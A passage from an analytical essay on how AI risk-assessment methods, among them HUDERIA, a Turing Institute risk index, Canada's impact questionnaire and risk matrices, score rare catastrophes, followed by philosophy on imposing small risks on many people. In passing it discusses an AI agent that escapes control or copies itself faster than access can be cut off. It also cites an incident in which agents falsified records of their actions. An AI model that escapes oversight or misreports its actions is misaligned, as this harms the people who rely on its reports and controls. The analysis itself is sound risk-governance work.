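The sector table illustrates the risk of relying on the lists alone. For energy management in the private sector, it lists only one area of concern, equality and non-discrimination. Suppose a company uses AI to balance a regional electricity grid, and a fault leaves 300,000 homes without power for two days in January. An assessor who followed only that row would check whether the power cuts affected some groups more than others. This is worth knowing, but old people in unheated homes and patients on ventilators would be in danger even if the cuts affected every group equally.

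The row for public infrastructure also covers energy management, and its eight areas include physical integrity and health. A power cut is equally dangerous to a patient on a ventilator whether a company or a city runs the grid, so the difference between the two rows is hard to defend and looks like an oversight. The private-sector rows for vehicle manufacturing and construction also leave out physical integrity, although badly made cars and buildings kill people, while the rows for manufacturing and agriculture include it.

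A careful assessor would still identify most of what the table leaves out, because B.3.2 covers outages and disruptions when an AI system replaces part of the critical infrastructure, and A.1.1 covers malfunctions that lead to safety incidents. The omissions are a serious weakness mainly for assessors who use the table as a checklist, which is common.

The row for information technology and networks in the private sector is the most relevant to examples B and C. It lists seven areas: privacy, equality, expression, property, education, culture and children. It omits physical integrity, and none of the sixteen private-sector rows includes democracy or the rule of law. A company that started from its own row would therefore not be directed to the right to life or the survival of democratic institutions. The row for life sciences and epidemiology includes physical integrity and health, so it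 might suit the developer in example B better, but the developer would have to classify its model by what an attacker might do with it rather than by what the company sells.

### Lists that users may change

Much of this criticism has a fair answer. No general method for every AI system, from spelling checkers to surveillance networks, could list every disaster. The Council of Europe calls its lists illustrative and non-exhaustive, and expects to adapt them as technology and law develop. Weapons uplift can therefore fall within HUDERIA even though no entry names it, just as a new kind of discrimination could. Users can also combine HUDERIA with other methods, and one of its stated aims is to be compatible with technical standards for managing risk. A developer could test its model for dangerous capabilities, trace how its controls might fail, and include the results in the assessment under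 B.4.1, B.6.6 and C.6.1.

This answer works better for the areas of concern than for triage. An assessor who notices a missing harm can add it to an open list, but one who stops early at triage may never look for missing harms. States may also leave out areas 16 and 17, just as they may add an area on mass casualties, and because HUDERIA is optional, nobody has to explain the choice. Developers who already worry about a catastrophic hazard are the most likely to add it to the list.

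A state could make HUDERIA cover catastrophes with small changes. It could add mass casualties and loss of control to the examples in areas 1, 16 and 17, include physical integrity in the row for information technology, and let assessors stop early only when the possible harm is minor as well as unlikely. The treaty would permit this, because states may adapt HUDERIA in whole or in part. But the changes would reach few of the leading developers. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and China has not signed it. In the EU, a company would use the revised method only if it chose to or if a future law required it.

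## How severity and likelihood scores treat rare disasters

Assessors who use HUDERIA consider severity and probability together but decide for themselves how much weight to give each. An earlier version would have settled this with a formula. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) developed the formula at the Alan Turing Institute and sent it to the Council of Europe that September in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*. The Council dropped the formula from the text it later adopted. The formula is still a good test of scoring in general, because Leslie and colleagues knew the research on how such scores go wrong and tried to guard against it.

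### The Turing Institute's risk index

Under the proposal, a project team estimates the likelihood of each of forty harms, such as humiliation, discrimination and loss of life. Each harm then receives a risk index, which is the sum of three scores.

| Score | Gravity of the harm | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | 1 to 10,000 | |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | 10,001 to 100,000 | Unlikely |
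| 1.5 | | 100,001 to 1,000,000 | |
| 2 | Serious | Over 1,000,000 | Possible |
| 3 | Critical | | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic | | Very likely |

The index runs from 2.5 to 10. A score of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Severity, which combines gravity and the number of people affected, can contribute up to six points, and likelihood up to four. Leslie and colleagues gave severity more weight because the UN guide treats it as the predominant factor.

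An unlikely catastrophe that affects more than a million people scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, the same as a minor harm that is very likely to affect as many people (1 + 2 + 4). The table compares invented cases by score and expected deaths per year.

| Invented case | Index | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% chance that a clinic's app gives two million patients the wrong opening hours | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 0 |
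| A 5% chance that a fault in a medical app with two million users kills one of them | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0.05 |
| A 0.4% chance that a model helps attackers kill two million people | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 8,000 |
| A 0.1% chance that an escaped agent causes the death of all eight billion people | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 8,000,000 |
| A 60% chance that a hospital tool used on 5,000 patients kills three of them | 4 + 0.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 1.8 |

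Human extinction gets the same score here as a wasted trip to the clinic, because all three scales stop too early to distinguish extreme cases. "Catastrophic" covers any harm that deprives people of the right to life, so a single death already scores 4. A harm with two million victims scores 2, as does one with eight billion. "Unlikely" ranges from a low chance to a "highly improbable" one, which could mean 5% or one in a billion.

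An unlikely harm can score at most 7, so it cannot reach the top band, which starts at 8. The hospital tool therefore ranks above extinction. It deserves urgent attention because three people will probably die, but a team working down the list by score would turn to the escaped agent only after dealing with the tool.

The industrial process and the laboratory also get very different scores, though both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year. If the process affects a town of 5,000 people, it scores 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5, a very high risk. The laboratory, with its 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million, scores 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5. Likelihood decides the order here, although Leslie and colleagues wanted severity to count for more. One could defend the gap on the ground that the process is almost certain to kill someone next year.

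The team also uses a single estimate of the number of people affected for every harm the system might cause. The estimate covers everyone the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project scaled up as well as it could. In example C, a developer with 3,000 staff who plans to use the agent only on the company's own computers might answer 3,000. Loss of control would then score 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, a moderate risk. A developer who counted everyone alive as indirectly affected would get a score of 7.

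### The safeguards around the score

The proposal treats rare disasters better than the sums alone suggest. Teams have to score gravity for the worst case, so they cannot lower the score for a possible massacre by averaging it with milder outcomes. Any harm that could kill therefore scores at least 5.5, and no catastrophe can be rated low risk. The discarded formula is safer in this respect than HUDERIA's triage rule, which lets an assessor stop early just because a harm is unlikely.

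If a team rates a harm as unlikely but its index is still moderate or high, the team must also consult experts and stakeholders to confirm that the probability is low. The overall advice follows the highest index on the list, so low scores for other harms do not weaken it. The difference between an index of 7 and one of 8 matters less than it seems, because Leslie and colleagues give nearly the same general advice for high and very high risks. Both call for full diligence in managing the risks and comprehensive engagement with the people affected, but Leslie and colleagues explicitly ask whether a risk is unacceptable only when it is very high.

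Two further safeguards lie outside the index. First, some answers earlier in the questionnaire count as "prohibitive" and call for preventive measures regardless of the index score. Second, the index is only a preliminary step to help the team decide how much work to do, and the full impact assessment that follows either leaves out probability or treats it as secondary to severity.

The main gap is in the extra advice for large, long-term projects. A project that could affect more than 100,000 people for over ten years should have an oversight board that represents them, and should undergo a complete human rights impact assessment. This advice applies only if the team gives at least one of the relevant harms a likelihood of 2 or more. A developer who rated every catastrophe as unlikely would not receive it, although an oversight board might be most useful for unlikely catastrophes.

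So the choice between "unlikely" and "possible" matters a great deal. Leslie and colleagues define a possible harm as one that carries a moderate risk and "may occur", but they give no percentages or time period. The attack in example B has a yearly chance of 0.6%. One developer could call that "unlikely" and score it 7. Another could reason that such an attack may well occur in the next few decades, call it "possible", score it 8, and set up the oversight board. Consultation would help only a little, because experts can agree that an attack is unlikely while disagreeing about whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, and the index is the same either way.

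Even the index's designers found its results hard to predict. For example, they describe a serious harm that is likely to affect up to 10,000 people as a high risk, but their formula scores it 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

### Mantelero's criticism

Mantelero criticizes how the index is built, mostly with ordinary rights harms in mind. Leslie and colleagues explain why severity should outweigh likelihood, but not why the ratio should be six to four. Their gravity scale also defines "serious" harms as temporary and "critical" harms as enduring, although a serious harm can be permanent. The risk bands leave little room for moderate risks between low and high.

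The best of these objections is to scoring by the number of people affected. Suppose a national health system discriminates against people with a rare disease that only 5,000 people in the country have. The index gives this the lowest score for people affected, although the system may harm every one of them. Mantelero would instead count the share of the relevant group that is affected. That works well for the patients, but it would make the problem with catastrophes worse, because harm to all 5,000 patients would get the same score as harm to all eight billion people, since both affect 100% of the relevant group.

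Mantelero also proposes replacing numerical scores with expert ratings from low to very high. The experts would rate the probability of harm, the share of the group exposed to it, the gravity of the harm, and the effort needed to reverse it. They would combine the first two ratings into likelihood and the last two into severity, then combine likelihood and severity into a separate result for each right. They would choose the grid for combining ratings to suit the case and record their reasons.

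For rare disasters, the labels are more informative than a sum, because an entry such as "low likelihood, very high severity" shows what kind of risk it is, while a 7 could be almost anything. But someone still has to decide which colour that entry gets and whether it comes before "high likelihood, medium severity". Mantelero leaves this to the experts' judgement. Like "catastrophic", "very high" has no upper limit, so a team may use it for one death or for a billion.

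### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal directive requires departments that automate administrative decisions to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they begin designing a system and again before it goes into operation. The current version has 65 questions about risk, and each answer adds points to a score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
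| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department's points, as a percentage of 169, determine the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything above that is Level IV (very high impact). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover protective measures. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The level determines what the department has to do. For instance, projects at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada.

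Likelihood does not have its own score. The government's list of topics for the impact area includes rights, health, economic interests, and the duration and reversibility of a decision's effects, but not their probability. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows that an older version included probability in its wording, asking the department to say what the impacts on people's health, rights and other interests "will likely be". Someone who takes that wording literally would describe the expected impacts and leave out an unlikely disaster.

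That assessment also shows where the points come from. The department wanted to use machine learning to sort a backlog of employment insurance claims that might need recalculation, and to close those for which the model predicted no change in benefits. The project scored 30 points, which put it at Level I with no peer review. Of those, 18 came from the questions about data. Using several data sources and connecting to other computer systems each added four points. The five questions about rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" every time. It gave this answer for economic interests even though it described a worst case in which someone entitled to a higher benefit does not get it.

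Mantelero counts a maximum of 20 points for those five questions in the older version, or four each. A very high impact on people's health would therefore have added no more points than a connection to another computer system. Mantelero considers such totals incompatible with fundamental rights law, because good data protection cannot make up for discrimination in a credit scoring system. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes, since well-managed data does not make mass death less serious.

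The total has since risen from 126 points to 169, while the impact area's share has fallen only slightly, from 33% to 31%. If a department chose the worst answer to all twenty impact questions and scored nothing elsewhere, it would have 52 points, or 31%, and its project would be at Level II. The worst answer to a single impact question adds 2.6 points on average, or about 1.5% of the total.

When officials don't know an answer, the government instructs them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is more worrying for rare hazards, because a department that had never investigated whether its system could fail disastrously would score lower than one that had investigated and found a danger.

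The government designed the questionnaire for decisions about benefits, permits and the like, where the effects are mostly frequent and modest. Neither example B nor example C is an administrative decision, so it would be unfair to judge the questionnaire as a failed test for catastrophes. The current version does include the risk that someone might exploit the system. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* also reports more detailed questions on systems, algorithms and impacts after a review of the directive. The officials in charge told the World Privacy Forum, for its *AI Governance on the Ground*, that the tool is a work in progress. But if someone extended such a questionnaire to frontier AI by adding a few questions about weapons, the new answers would have little effect on the total score.

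### Cox on risk matrices

Engineers and managers had this problem long before AI. Many of them use a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating such as "low" or "high". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes these grids mathematically and finds that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks often fall in the same cell, which Cox calls "range compression". Giving both one death and eight billion deaths a score of 7 is an extreme case.

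A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox in which two hazards from leaking fuel are misranked under an American military standard. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common.

An invented example shows how this last result can happen. In it, a company rates a hazard as "low" if its probability is under 50% and its loss under €50 million, "medium" if only one is higher, and "high" if both are.

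| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40% | €35 million | €14 million | Low |
| Fire | 10% | €65 million | €6.5 million | Medium |
| Theft | 65% | €10 million | €6.5 million | Medium |

The flood has by far the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. In each row, the percentage and the number of millions add up to 75, and for any hazards that follow this pattern, every "medium" one has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium hazard would always be wrong, so it would be better to toss a coin and be right half the time. The pattern is common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), because many organisations face a mixture of frequent small problems and rare large ones.

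AI risks follow this pattern too, from wrong opening hours to weapons. Cox's result is consistent with a matrix either underrating or overrating disasters, depending on where the designer draws the lines. In the example, the matrix overrates the rare fire just as much as the common theft.

Rights specialists have a partial reply to Cox, who judges a ranking by expected loss. Leslie and colleagues, who cite Cox, deny that human rights risks can be reduced to a calculation of costs and benefits. If expected loss is the wrong standard, a ranking that departs from it is not necessarily mistaken. But this reply does not cover range compression, because the number of victims is part of severity under the UN principles. A scale that gives two million deaths and eight billion the same score therefore also fails by the standards of human rights practice.

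Some safety researchers still favor matrices. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them for comparing risks and setting priorities, though they advise companies to combine several techniques. Using a matrix seems reasonable for a first sorting, as long as nobody treats a risk's position in it as the final assessment.

### Logarithmic scales

The simplest repair is to let the scales run further. On a logarithmic scale, each step stands for a tenfold change, so one death scores 0, ten deaths 1, a hundred deaths 2 and a million deaths 6. A certain event scores 0, a 1-in-10 chance −1 and a 1-in-100,000 chance −5. Adding the two scores is then the same as multiplying the probability by the loss, because

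log(p × L) = log p + log L.

The industrial process (0 + 1) and the laboratory (−5 + 6) both score 1, as they should if their expected losses are equal. In the earlier table, the faulty medical app would score about −1.3, the hospital tool 0.3, the attack 3.9 and the escaped agent 6.9.

Leslie and colleagues also justify adding their scores by saying that the categories are roughly logarithmic. This is true of the head-counts, where each half point represents about ten times as many people. A full point on the likelihood scale should then represent a hundredfold increase in probability. But if "very likely" means a 90% chance, "likely" would have to mean 0.9%, whereas they define a likely harm as one that will probably occur. They deliberately used half points to give the number of people less weight, but as a result the sum does not track expected loss.

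A proper logarithmic scale still needs an estimate of probability. If the chance that the agent kills everyone could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion, its score could be anywhere from 6.9 to 0.9. At the top of that range, the agent outranks everything else in the table by a wide margin, and at the bottom it is not far above the hospital tool. The scale usefully shows how much the ranking depends on the estimated probability, but it doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

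Extinction would also rank first on any list that combined different kinds of harm, as AlgorithmWatch feared. Users of the scale would therefore do better to keep a separate list for each kind of harm, much as Mantelero wants a separate result for each right.

### Severity overrides

Another fix is to require a full assessment of any hazard above a certain severity, however unlikely it seems. In the Turing proposal, an override could rate any harm that might kill more than a thousand people as very high. Example B would then move from 7 into the top band, and oversight by the board would no longer depend on a word like "possible". In Canada's questionnaire, one answer could place a project directly in Level IV, so that 168 other points could not outweigh it.

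An override needs no probability at first, which makes it attractive when nobody has a good estimate. But like any ranking by severity alone, it has to exclude fanciful disasters by requiring some evidence that the harm could happen, such as an incident in which a similar system escaped its limits. If a ministry runs 300 AI systems and all of them trigger the override, it still has no way to choose among them.

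The override also doesn't determine how much to spend. It sends the hazard to a specialist, who must then assess how likely it is or how well the defences would hold. Koessler and Schuett include a matrix that may help, in which the analyst rates vulnerability instead of likelihood. In example B, the developer does not know how many murderous groups exist but can find out how easily a tester gets past the model's refusals. In example C, an engineer can test whether the agent copies itself faster than anyone can cut off its access.

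### Ranges of probability

An assessor who cannot give a single probability may still be able to give a range. Suppose specialists put the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance would save between 50 and 5,000 lives a year on average. If the safeguard costs €10 million a year, that is between €2,000 and €200,000 for each life, and most governments would pay even the higher price. The developer can therefore decide whether to adopt the safeguard without a more precise estimate.

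If the safeguard costs €10 billion a year, each life saved costs between €2 million and €200 million. The decision then depends on what the specialists don't know, so the sensible next step is to pay for research that narrows the range.

Koessler and Schuett recommend producing such estimates with the Delphi technique, which collects and combines the forecasts of many experts. The experts can take part anonymously, so a prominent expert's forecast need not sway the others. Mantelero would have the experts record how reliable their evidence is and how far they agree. This record matters more for a catastrophe than for the welfare office. An estimate of "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" could come from years of testing or from an afternoon's discussion, and readers can't tell which from the figures alone.

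A range of probability estimates can be misleadingly narrow, because experts who share an assumption, for example that terrorists are incompetent, can agree closely and all be wrong. A range that reflects the full uncertainty may be so wide, from practically zero to several per cent a year, that it supports any decision. It is still better than ticking "unlikely", because a regulator who sees the range can tell that nobody knows the probability.

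### Thresholds

A regulator can also forbid any system that exceeds a limit set in advance, such as a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. In principle this handles rare disasters well, because reducing frequent small harms cannot make up for exceeding the limit. In practice, nobody could confirm from experience that a system meets this limit. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is no higher than 1 in 100,000, an inspector would need about 300,000 years without such an accident. The developer would have to estimate the chance from a model of how accidents happen, and the estimate would be only as reliable as the model.

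Limits on what a system can do are easier to check. A regulator could bar companies from releasing a model without strong safeguards if it helps untrained people complete more than three of the ten hardest steps in making a weapon. Testers can measure that before release. The choice of three is arbitrary, and the test doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model, but the developer doesn't have to guess that number. Such a threshold works only for dangers that somebody has thought of and can test. It also assumes that the test results are genuine, which is harder to assume after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents falsified some records of their actions.

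AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asks the Canadian government for scenario planning and mandatory safety cases, as in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Leslie and colleagues had proposed something similar to the Council of Europe, an "assurance case" in which the team links each claim to the evidence for it. Such an argument takes far longer to produce than a score, and a regulator needs skilled staff to find its flaws, so it would suit a handful of frontier models better than the hundreds of ordinary systems a government runs. But a developer who wrote "an attack is unlikely" in a safety case would have to give evidence for that claim.

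## Whether a small risk to everyone wrongs anyone

Even with better evidence about the probability of an attack, it would be unclear who has moral grounds to complain when a developer exposes everyone to a risk too small for any one person to worry about. If no one does, an assessor has no infringement to record.

Suppose a new technology gives each of the world's eight billion people a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying next year. If the risks are independent, as with rare allergic reactions, one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely. About 800,000 people will die, and the total will almost certainly be within 3,000 of that figure. If the risks are fully correlated, either everyone dies or no one does. In an intermediate case, the danger could strike whole cities, with a separate 1-in-10,000 chance for each of 8,000 cities of a million people.

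| | Independent | City by city | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 45% | 99.99% |
| Chance that more than a million die | Practically zero | 19% | 0.01% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.01% |

The first two rows are the same for a certain loss of 800,000 lives and a small chance of extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether the other rows matter morally, starting with what a person exposed to a risk can object to.

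### Rights against risk

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) treats rights as boundaries around a person that others may not cross without consent. Breaking someone's arm crosses a boundary, but almost everything people do has some small chance of injuring somebody. Nozick therefore asks how low the probability of a rights violation must be before imposing that risk is no longer itself a violation.

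One answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and forbid any action for which the result exceeds a fixed limit. But in the tradition Nozick is defending, stealing a penny violates a right, so the limit would have to be tiny. If death is as bad for a person as losing €5 million, a 1-in-500-million chance of death is as bad as losing one cent. A neighbour who cooks with gas might exceed that. A higher limit would allow cooking, but Nozick could find no principled place to put it. People also judge risks by what they are for. Nozick points out that a society may allow trains while forbidding compulsory Russian roulette, even if the gun has enough empty chambers to be no more dangerous to a passer-by than the trains.

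Nozick considers whether a society should forbid a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates those it harms, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed. Compensating the victims of the independent risk at €5 million a death would cost about €4 trillion, the same as paying all eight billion people €500 each for their exposure.

With the correlated risk, paying everyone exposed would still cost €4 trillion, but a company that had to pay only actual victims would almost certainly pay nothing. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A duty to compensate victims therefore gives the company no financial reason to prevent extinction. Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed may be the next best solution when nobody can make up for a death, though it would be enormously cumbersome.

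Charles Fried proposes that people allow one another to impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick objects that children who die from such risks never get to use that freedom. The bargain also fits frontier AI development badly, because most of the people a developer might endanger will never be able to impose a comparable risk on the developer.

Judith Jarvis Thomson separates the risk from the harm in *Imposing Risks*, an essay in a 1986 collection. In her example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson holds that it was permissible to turn on the stove but that she ought not to have caused the death. It is hard to accept both claims, because turning on the stove was all she did to cause the death. Still, many people would feel that the neighbour was wronged, even if nobody was to blame.

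If whether someone has been wronged depends on the actual outcome, the independent risk will wrong about 800,000 people, while the correlated risk will almost certainly wrong nobody. A developer cannot use that standard in advance. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek criticises Thomson's reliance on the actual facts. He would judge a risk by the evidence, and expects people to take reasonable care to investigate before they act. He also believes a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows, because it can diminish their autonomy. On that view, all eight billion people might have a very slight complaint in both cases.

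### Identified and statistical lives

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public would send plenty of money to save a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation, but that few people would give anything if they heard that, without a sales tax, hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives because nobody knows in advance which of them will die.

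Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces the phrase "value of statistical life" to Schelling's essay. Schelling wanted economists to value changes in risk instead of the lives of particular people. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay €500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay €5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists now routinely use such figures to judge spending on safety. Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of putting a price on life, but Banzhaf thinks his approach only made it more complicated. The value of a statistical life is the same for independent and correlated risks, because it depends only on what each person would pay to reduce their own risk.

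The difference between identified and statistical lives matters when money is short. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, the philosopher Johann Frick discusses a real case in which a government with a limited budget can treat people who already have AIDS or spend the money on prevention, which might save more lives overall. The patients can say that they will die without treatment, while each person who might benefit from prevention can say only that it would slightly lower their risk.

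### Complaints before and after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) makes such individual complaints the basis of a moral theory called contractualism. An act is permissible only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, and may not add their complaints together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example, in which a worker at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks. Engineers can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him no matter how many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

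When a choice involves risk, a contractualist has to decide when to measure people's complaints against it. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint depends on their prospects before the outcome, so a complaint against a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is only about one ten-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. On the ex post view, the complaint depends on what will happen to somebody, even if nobody yet knows to whom. Scanlon originally held the ex post view.

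*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view with a vaccine example, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so about 1,000 will die. On the ex post view, the government should choose Vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

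But suppose full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to each child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Every parent who cared only about their own child would choose Vaccine 2. Frick concludes that the government should choose it as well, since it can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. Frick would reject a third vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the government knew, because those children could object to certain death. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

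James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between the ex post and ex ante views as a dilemma. On the ex post view, a government could hardly justify most public policy, because roads, hospitals and power stations all eventually kill someone. On the ex ante view, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits, which it was supposed to replace.

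Suppose the technology would give all eight billion people a shorter working week, and each person would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death in exchange. By Frick's argument, the technology would then be permissible whether the risks are independent or correlated. A developer could tell each person that it had acted in their interest, even though about 800,000 people would die if the risks were independent, and everyone might die if they were correlated.

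### Objections to the ex ante view

Rüger's main objection also uses an example, in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would spare her.

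Suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore favours killing the person in the ordinary box. Rüger thinks that being unable to see into the boxes cannot make this right. The result also depends on how many hostages would escape a minor injury, and contractualists wanted to avoid that kind of adding up. Frick could give the serious answer that every hostage would have agreed to the choice beforehand, but this would be little comfort to the person in the ordinary box.

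Another difficulty is the priority that the ex ante view gives to identified people. In Frick's example, a mining company can rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the same money on making the mine safer, which would reduce each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because nobody else has a complaint as strong as Jones's. If there were 1,000 other miners, however, the safety work would save about twenty lives. Frick concedes that the ex ante view goes too far here and that the company should also consider people's well-being overall. Rüger regards this as an ad hoc repair.

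Francis (2024) gives a larger version of the problem in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. A lottery will choose 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on a strict ex ante view the rescuer should save Ted. Francis finds that conclusion plainly false, and it is hard to disagree.

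*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) concludes that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a risk was in everyone's interest beforehand, those it later harmed seem to have no complaint. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), John finds that the ex ante view explains many common intuitions about prevention, but accepts that it may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

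Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view while giving some unidentified people a stronger complaint. In one example, a dust cloud will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, the one with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and faces certain death, so Steuwer does not discount the complaint. If a random process would choose the victim later, each person's complaint would be tiny. Similarly, if 800,000 of the eight billion people already had a hidden trait that would make the technology deadly to them, their actual risk would be 100%, and "1 in 10,000 each" would describe only what the assessor knew.

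### Does it matter whether people die together?

Some versions of the ex post view make the chance of extinction easier to justify than the independent risk, even though the view gives more attention to the dead. Steuwer describes a version that counts the complaint of an unknown victim only if somebody is certain to be harmed. The independent risk would then be very hard to justify, while the correlated risk of extinction would raise no such complaint. Steuwer objects that certainty is a poor threshold. If a coin toss will harm one of two people, the victim's complaint would not count merely because the coin might land on its edge. Even the 800,000 deaths from the independent risk are not strictly certain.

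Steuwer thinks supporters of the ex post view should instead discount complaints by the probability of harm. They could rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and give a complaint to whoever occupies each place. With the independent risk, roughly the first 800,000 complaints are almost as strong as a complaint against certain death, and the rest are close to zero. With the correlated risk, all eight billion complaints are one ten-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. The complaints add up to the equivalent of 800,000 deaths in both cases, but a contractualist who compares only the strongest complaints would find the independent risk about 10,000 times worse.

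Another version of contractualism bases the strength of a complaint on the full harm, however unlikely it is. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) uses this version. It gives a possible victim of extinction as strong a complaint as a victim of the independent risk. But it would give an equally strong complaint to a possible victim of a one-in-a-billion risk, so it makes James's worry about ordinary public policy worse.

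| How to judge complaints | Independent risk | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Eight billion slight complaints | Eight billion slight complaints |
| Ex post, only if harm is certain | About 800,000 full complaints, if "practically certain" is enough | None |
| Ex post, discounted by probability | About 800,000 nearly full complaints | Eight billion slight complaints |
| Ex post, not discounted | Full complaints | Full complaints |

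Philosophers who think the difference does not matter can appeal to a principle, formulated by Steuwer, that two cases deserve the same treatment if they have the same expected number of victims and differ only in the spread of possible losses. Under this principle, the greater chance that nobody dies exactly balances the chance that many more people die. The philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees and thinks the spread matters in itself.

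Zameska also rejects the principle, using a choice between firing a revolver with a single bullet at a person and destroying a closed box that may have a person inside. Each act has a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, nobody is owed a justification. This reasoning could matter for people not yet born, but it does not separate the independent risk from the correlated one, since all eight billion people exist in both cases.

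Francis rejects the comparison of strongest complaints altogether when the risk is death. In another example, eight million New Yorkers face a 1-in-10,000 chance of all dying together, while 100 Texans face certain death. On the usual ex ante and ex post views, a rescuer should save the Texans, because each New Yorker's complaint is too slight to count against certain death. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, because what they stand to lose is just as serious and the expected number of deaths among them is 800. By the same reasoning, if both groups were a thousand times larger, Francis would prevent a 1-in-10,000 chance of eight billion people all dying together rather than save 100,000 people from certain death.

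There are reasons beyond expected deaths to think either risk is worse. The independent risk seems less fair, because 800,000 people die so that the others can have a shorter working week. With the correlated risk, nobody gets that benefit while others die. On the other hand, extinction would also end every language, institution and shared project, and leave nobody to mourn or rebuild. The two risks are equally bad only if killing everyone is exactly 10,000 times as bad as killing 800,000 people, and these further losses make it more plausible that extinction is worse than that. But they are not any one person's complaint, so a contractualist would need some other kind of reason to count them.

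### What to add to an assessment form

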